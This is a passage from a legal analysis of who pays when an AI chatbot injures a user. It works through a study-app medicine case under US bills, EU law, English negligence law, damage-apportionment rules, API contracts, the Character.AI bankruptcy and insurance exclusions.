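| Small deployers | Same rules as others | Exempt if they have fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users |
| Danger presumed not obvious to | Users under 18 | Users under 17 |
| Reward for good practice | Compliance with safety rules is evidence, but not a complete defence | Documented testing, disclosure and risk management create a presumption that the product is not defective |
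| Effect on state common law | Overrides it only where they conflict | Adds to it, unless they directly conflict |

The exemption would free the twelve-person firm from the bills' rules on deployers, but ordinary negligence law would still apply. Excusing small companies from paperwork is reasonable, but an injury is just as serious when a small company causes it. The exemption would also cover a company with thousands of employees if its product had just launched and had few users.

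Both Illinois bills appear to contain two drafting mistakes. They list careless design, careless warnings and a broken warranty with "and", whereas the AI LEAD Act joins its four claims with "or". Read literally, the Illinois wording would require an injured person to prove all three. The presumption for good practice also depends on what "that deployer" did, even for steps only a developer could take, such as documenting the training data. Legislators should correct both points before passing either bill.

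### Federal proposals in late 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals on the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

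Only the SAFE AI Act's liability clause comes close to covering the study app case. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This wording fits a model that breaks into a stranger's computer better than one that gives a user bad advice. The girl could argue that she is a third party because she has no contract with the developer, and that the model's "yes" was an unintended action. The developer would answer that it intended the model to reply to users' questions. If the clause is supposed to protect the users of other companies' apps, its drafters should mention those users explicitly.

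### Whether to write a duty of care into statute

Some advocates want legislatures to state a duty of care directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill for states. According to its summary, the *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill One Pager* (2026), the bill would create a "child-specific duty of care" and a right to sue, and require independent safety testing before release, while keeping existing tort claims. Under the *Safe AI for Kids Act Model Bill* (2026) itself, a developer that deploys its own system is also an operator.

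A statute has some clear advantages. A claimant would not have to persuade a judge that a duty exists, and a company would know its duty before anyone was hurt. A statute can also cover emotional harm, which negligence law mostly does not. According to the findings in the AI LEAD Act, unpredictable liability is especially hard on small businesses.

Opponents can reply that a statutory duty to take "reasonable care" repeats the common law and leaves its difficult questions unanswered. A detailed duty is more predictable, but it may become outdated as products change. Companies may also respond by excluding minors, as SB 1119 allows. Lecher reports a related objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which said the social media law Newsom signed the same day would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

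The case for a statutory duty is strongest for developers that supply other companies' apps, because their duty at common law is the most doubtful. But state legislatures have mostly written detailed duties for deployers, which courts would probably have held responsible anyway, and left the developer's duty to judges.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses some of the same words in different senses. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is someone who uses a system in the course of their work. The firm behind the study app would be the provider of an AI system, and a school that used the app would be the deployer. The company that trained the model would be the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

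Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended the distortion, because the article covers a system's effect as well as its objective. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

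A companion app that used a lonely child's attachment to stop the child from leaving could break this rule. The study app's careless answer to the girl about a sleep medicine probably would not, since the app did not exploit her age. The rule's list of vulnerabilities may also leave out some people, such as an adult in a sudden crisis who has no lasting disability or social disadvantage.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. Under Article 25, another company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give that company information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

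Article 25 would matter if a school started using the study app to grade pupils. It would make little difference to the girl's case, because the firm is already the app's provider and a tool for answering homework questions is probably not high-risk. Under the original timetable, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for some systems until December 2027, so a lawyer should check the current date for the system.

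**Informing downstream companies.** Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough up-to-date documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This is close to the specific notice that would help a developer under American law. An annex sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, usage policy and technical requirements, but not a list of known failures. A developer could therefore cover every item without mentioning failures on questions about medicines. A company building on the model would have to argue that nobody can have a good understanding of the model's limitations without that information.

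The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models with openly published weights and a free licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk as defined in the Act.

None of these articles gives an injured person a right to damages. People can complain to a national authority, but they have to seek compensation under another law.

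### The new Product Liability Directive

That law is usually national legislation based on an EU directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It imposes liability without proof of carelessness and covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health as well as physical injury, so a child could claim for diagnosed depression but not for merely being upset. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the needs of its intended users, so an app for teenagers must be safe for them.

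The maker of a component, which can be intangible, is liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective. The manufacturer of the finished product is also liable. A hosted model fits the description of an intangible component well, so the developer's position would be much less uncertain than in the United States. The developer would have a defence if the defect was due to the design of the product into which the firm had built the model. The developer would argue that the firm's code caused the problem, and the girl would argue that the model should have asked about other medicines regardless of what the code did.

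She would also have help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose documents, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect was likely.

According to the directive's introduction, "information" is not a product. A developer might therefore argue that a chatbot's answer is information, much as Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech. The argument seems weaker here because the directive expressly includes AI systems, but national courts will have to decide how to distinguish the software from the information.

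### England and Wales

The directive does not apply in England and Wales. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive, covers "goods", and it is doubtful whether software supplied without a physical object qualifies. An AI toy would qualify, but the study app might not.

Most claims would therefore rely on negligence. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues opinions on new technology, published a draft legal statement on liability for AI harms. It concludes that an AI cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, so a court must find a responsible person or company under ordinary legal principles. It also concludes that a company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI as it would be for an employee. The draft accepts that a company may be liable for its chatbot's false statements.

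The statement is an expert opinion and does not bind any court, but English judges have drawn on the Taskforce's earlier work on digital assets. The statement's approach raises the same questions about duty and control as the American cases. It does not assign safeguards to the developer or the deployer in advance.

### Where each regime puts the main duty

The table shows the position in early December 2026 and assumes that the study app was on sale in each place.

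| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty falls on | Would it reach the firm? | Would it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Operator | Probably, but it has no rule on medicines | Probably not |
| California SB 1119 | Most duties start 1 July 2027 | Operator | Probably, perhaps for medical advice | Probably not |
| California AB 316 | In force | Nobody; it removes a defence | Yes | Yes |
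| California SB 867 | Should start 1 January 2027 | Toymakers and sellers | No, the app is not a toy | No |
| Idaho and Nebraska chatbot laws | Start 1 July 2027 | Operator | Probably, but only the attorney general can act | No, a shield applies |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Operator | Probably | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Developer | Only if it counts as a developer, or the real developer cannot pay | Yes |
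| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590 | Bills | Developer | Not as a deployer, because it is too small | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | In force | Whoever supplies or uses the system | Unlikely on these facts | Unlikely on these facts |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force | Developer | No, but the firm should receive the documentation | Yes, though the girl could not claim damages |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer and component maker | Yes | Yes, if the model was defective |
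| English negligence law | In force | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Yes | Possibly |

In California today, the girl would have to sue for negligence and products liability, and AB 316 would block one defence. If the same thing happened after 1 July 2027, she could add a claim against the firm under SB 1119, and her lawyer would ask for the firm's risk assessment to see whether it mentioned medicines. Neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 would help her against the developer. In the EU, she could sue both companies under the same product liability rules if the app reached the market after 9 December 2026.

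## Dividing the damages, with a worked example

Suppose a jury finds both companies in the study app case liable to the girl. It must put a value on her injury and assign each company a percentage of the responsibility, along with any share that belongs to her. State law then determines how much each company pays, and the differences between states matter most when one company runs out of money.

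### How a jury sets the percentages

Lawyers call this method comparative fault. Pharmacy Times (2009) describes a trial over a patient who died after using two medicines together. The pharmacy chain blamed the doctor's prescribing and the patient's decision to leave without counselling. The jury found that the pharmacist's failure to warn was the principal cause.

A claimant's own share of fault reduces the award. In *Hreha v. Benscoter* (1989), a Pennsylvania case about complications after a hip replacement, the jury put 50% of the fault on the hospital, 15% on a doctor and 35% on the patient. Many states also bar claimants who were mostly to blame from recovering damages. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep an older rule under which even slight carelessness by the claimant can defeat a negligence claim, so the girl could recover nothing there if she were found 5% at fault.

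Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, jurors weigh the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how aware it was of the danger, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. Both factors count heavily against the firm, which had the record of the antidepressant and wrote the code that left it out. The developer knew less about this user, but it could have corrected its model for every app at once.

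*Riff*, the case of the migraine prescription with no maximum dose, gives some idea of how a jury might divide the fault on those facts. The jury assigned 65% to the pharmacy, according to a commentary on the Pennsylvania Superior Court's decision. The commentary calls both this share and the 40% assigned to a pharmacist in a similar English case large, because both courts regarded the doctor as primarily responsible. The firm, as the company closest to the user, could likewise bear the larger share. But one jury's percentages do not bind another, and the doctor in *Riff* had dealt directly with the patient, while the developer never dealt directly with the user.

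### Who pays under each rule

The following figures are invented. The jury values the girl's injury at $1,000,000 and assigns 65% of the fault to the firm, 30% to the developer and 5% to her. Because of her share, she can recover at most $950,000. The firm has $100,000 and no insurance that covers the claim.

Under *several-only liability*, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $300,000. The firm owes $650,000 but can pay only $100,000, so the girl collects $400,000.

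Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the whole $950,000 from either company. If the firm pays the $100,000 it has, the developer pays the other $850,000, which is $550,000 more than its share. The developer has a claim against the firm for the difference, but the firm has nothing left.

Many states mix the two rules. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics' *Pennsylvania Limits Joint and Several Liability* describes a 2002 statute under which most defendants responsible for less than 60% of the damages owed only their own share. A court later struck down the statute because of how the legislature had passed it, and Pennsylvania adopted a similar threshold in 2011. A 60% threshold would not help the girl, because the only company above it has no money.

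In a California negligence case, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, and severally liable for pain and distress. If $600,000 of the girl's damages were economic, she would collect between $690,000 and $790,000, depending on which part of the award the firm's $100,000 counted towards. Her lawyer would also have a reason to press the product claim, because a California appeals court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997) that companies strictly liable for the same defective product remain jointly liable for the whole award.

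A few states reallocate the uncollectable share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant. There, the developer and the girl would split the uncollectable $550,000 in the ratio 30 to 5, so the developer would pay about $471,000 of it and she would lose about $79,000.

| Rule | Developer pays | Firm pays | Girl collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
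| Joint only for defendants at 60% or more | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| California, negligence claim | $590,000 to $690,000 | $100,000 | $690,000 to $790,000 |
| Reallocation | about $771,000 | $100,000 | about $871,000 |
| Joint and several | $850,000 | $100,000 | $950,000 |

The firm pays the same $100,000 under every rule. The rules differ only in how they divide the unpaid $550,000 between the developer, which was 30% at fault, and the girl, who was 5% at fault.

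### If the developer had heard of earlier incidents

Now suppose that three other customers had told the developer months earlier that its model approved medicines without asking what else the user took, and that the developer had neither corrected the model nor warned anyone. A jury might then put 50% of the fault on the developer, 45% on the firm and 5% on the girl.

Under several-only liability, the developer would owe $500,000 and the girl would collect $600,000, which is $200,000 more than before. Under joint and several liability, she would still collect $950,000. The developer would still pay $850,000, but only $350,000 of that would exceed its share.

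The reports would help her most in a state that imposes joint liability on any defendant with at least half the fault, where they would raise her recovery from $400,000 to $950,000. If the developer's share of the fault were 49%, it would owe only $490,000, so the two sides might spend much of the trial arguing over one percentage point.

The split also depends on what the developer did with the reports. If it had passed them to the firm and the firm had ignored them, the firm's share should go up. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose liability for partial responsibility, in which a company has to report a problem even if it cannot solve it. They want overlapping duties because, when several companies are involved, each may escape liability by blaming the others. Their proposal suits a developer that learns of a fault in a customer's code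 that it can report but cannot fix.

If a developer gave its customers no way to report dangerous answers, a jury can also count that against the developer. Otherwise, developers could benefit from choosing not to know about them.

### Claims between the two companies

A defendant that pays more than its share can seek *contribution* from the others. In *Slaughter v. Pennsylvania X-Ray Corporation*, a truck struck and severely injured a man, and the truck's owner settled the man's claim in full for $1.5 million. The owner then went to trial against other companies that it said had contributed to the accident. The injured man was paid without having to wait for that trial.

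*Indemnity* shifts the whole loss instead of dividing it. In *Riff*, the Pennsylvania Superior Court refused the pharmacy indemnity because the pharmacy had itself been careless. The court treated the pharmacy and the doctor as jointly liable because they had similar duties, much the same evidence proved both claims, and the patient had suffered a single, indivisible injury. The girl's hospital stay is also a single injury.

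The court distinguished cases in which the maker or seller of a finished product sought indemnity from the maker of a faulty part. The firm could use that distinction if a court held it strictly liable for a defect in the model and found that the firm itself had not been careless. The study app's memory code makes that unlikely.

A settlement with one defendant can change how much the others owe. Pharmacy Times (2002) reports a case in which a doctor and a clinic settled for $10,000 over a prescription for a huge dose of a steroid. A jury then awarded $2.5 million against the pharmacy chain, and the trial court deducted only the $10,000. Other states deduct the settling party's whole share of fault. If the girl settled with the firm for $100,000 in a joint liability state, the developer would owe her $850,000 if the court deducted the settlement amount, or $300,000 if it deducted the firm's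 share of fault.

A defendant may also blame a company that is not a party to the case. Sample legislation from ACEP, an association of American emergency doctors, lets the jury consider a non-party's fault if the claimant has settled with it, or if a defendant names it within 90 days of the start of the case. In a several-only state, the developer would want the jury to assign as much fault as possible to a bankrupt firm, which might have nobody in court to defend it.

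### What API contracts change

The contract between the two companies can replace the jury's division with a different one. The three main developers' published standard terms follow a similar pattern. The table gives OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 and Google's general API terms, which its Gemini terms build on. Developers revise these documents and large customers negotiate their own, so a lawyer needs the version that applied on the day of the injury.

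| | Customer covers the developer against | Developer covers the customer against | Limit on the developer's liability to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claims about the customer's app, its inputs or its breach of the rules | Intellectual property claims | Generally 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic | Claims about the customer's inputs or its breach of the rules | Intellectual property claims | Generally 12 months' fees |
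| Google | Claims about misuse, breach of the terms or the customer's content | No general cover for injuries | Generally 6 months' fees |

None of these terms requires the developer to cover a deployer's loss when the model injures a user. They mostly shift that loss to the deployer. If the firm broke the developer's rule on safeguards for minors, the developer could demand that the firm reimburse everything the developer had paid the girl, including the developer's own 30% share. Some courts read such clauses narrowly when a company seeks reimbursement for its own carelessness, and in any event the firm has only $100,000.

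The liability cap matters more when the deployer has the money. Suppose a large company ran the study app, paid the girl the full $950,000 and asked the developer for its $300,000 share. If the company had paid the developer $18,000 in fees over the past year, the developer would argue that the cap reduced the claim to that amount. The company would reply that its right to contribution comes from tort law, not the contract. The result would depend on the contract's wording and the state's law.

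These clauses do not reduce what the girl can claim from either company, because she never agreed to them. The firm's terms of use might also include protections for the developer, but a minor can usually cancel such a contract. The AI LEAD Act would bar unreasonable limits on liability even between the companies.

### What happened when Character.AI ran out of money

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists two kinds of AI company that are vulnerable to bankruptcy, one of which is businesses that depend on AI infrastructure they may not own or control. Many deployers fit that description, but the best-known failure so far is a company that began by building its own model.

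Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that lists high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" as causes. It also cites a 404 Media report that the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

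JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle *Garcia* and similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Those settlements covered particular families. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that there was no fund for anyone else and that litigation kept growing.

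At the auction in December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney won a licence and certain legal claims for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). A hearing on both sales is due on 7 and 8 December.

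As of 5 December, there appears to be no public plan for what injured users will receive. Bankruptcy law nevertheless explains much of their position:

- **Lawsuits stop.** The filing automatically pauses suits against the company, and injured users must submit claims in the bankruptcy by a deadline.
- **Others come first.** An injured user is normally an unsecured creditor, who gets paid after lenders with collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy itself. A family still waiting for settlement money from the company would probably be in the same position.
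- **The buyer aims to leave old claims behind.** The company wants to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Users injured before the sale would then have to look to the sale proceeds and any insurance.

Notice is particularly important for children, because a family that has not yet connected a child's injury with the app may not know there is anything to object to. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a minor filed a statement on the sale through her guardian, and that the company dropped a paragraph treating a creditor's failure to object as consent. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the sale in the General Motors bankruptcy did not bar certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had not given the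 affected drivers proper notice.

Evidence may also disappear when the old company closes, because the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but an injured child's lawyer should ask the court to preserve the relevant conversations before then. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions on users' data and the platform that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. The order approving the sale could still add some of them.

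At this point, a solvent co-defendant is very valuable to injured users. The pause on lawsuits does not usually protect other companies, and the US Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan cannot release them from claims without the claimants' consent. Users with good evidence that Google supplied part of the app could therefore keep suing Google. Users injured more recently may have more trouble finding such a co-defendant. Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, and a developer that only published its weights is harder to hold liable.

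### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance could have paid the firm's share, but a small deployer may have no cover for an injury like the girl's, even if it holds both general and professional liability policies. General liability policies usually cover bodily injury, but Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. Professional liability policies, which software companies buy to cover mistakes in their work, often exclude bodily injury.

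Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several types of professional and management policy, which would remove coverage for claims based on almost any use of AI.

Specialist policies have also appeared. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool underperforms. It tests the model first and pays if performance later falls. Such a policy might not help with the study app, because if the model had never asked about other medicines, its performance would not have fallen. A deployer should therefore ask whether a policy covers physical injury to a user from a wrong answer, including one the model would have given from the start.

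### Whether the solvent developer should pay

One objection to joint liability is that it makes deployers careless. If the developer will pay for the harm, a small deployer has less reason to prevent it, and careful deployers may pay higher API prices to cover the harm caused by careless ones.

The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the firm is careless under both rules for the same reason, which is that it lacks money. Suppose a $1,000 change to the firm's code would remove a 0.5% chance of the girl's accident. A firm that could pay its full $650,000 share would expect to lose $3,250 without the change, so it would spend the $1,000. A firm with only $100,000 would expect to lose $500 under either rule, so it would not.

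Joint liability raises the developer's expected cost from $1,500 to $4,250 for each app like this one, at the same 0.5% risk. The developer could therefore spend up to $2,750 more per app on preventing the accident and still save money. It might require the firm to show test results, or to carry $1 million of insurance before serving teenagers. If the firm carried that insurance, the girl would collect $950,000 under either rule and the developer would pay only its $300,000 share.

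The part about prices is harder to answer. Careful deployers would bear some of the extra cost, and if insurers exclude chatbot injuries, requiring insurance could effectively ban small firms. A developer might also refuse all apps for children because that is cheaper than checking them. The developer can limit these effects by requiring insurance only where the danger is serious, accepting a smaller policy from a firm that blocks medical questions, or buying group cover for its customers.

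The case for joint liability is strongest when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can then set these conditions and cut off a customer that ignores them. A developer that has published its model's weights can write conditions into the licence but has little power to enforce them, so making it pay an insolvent deployer's share would do less to prevent future injuries.
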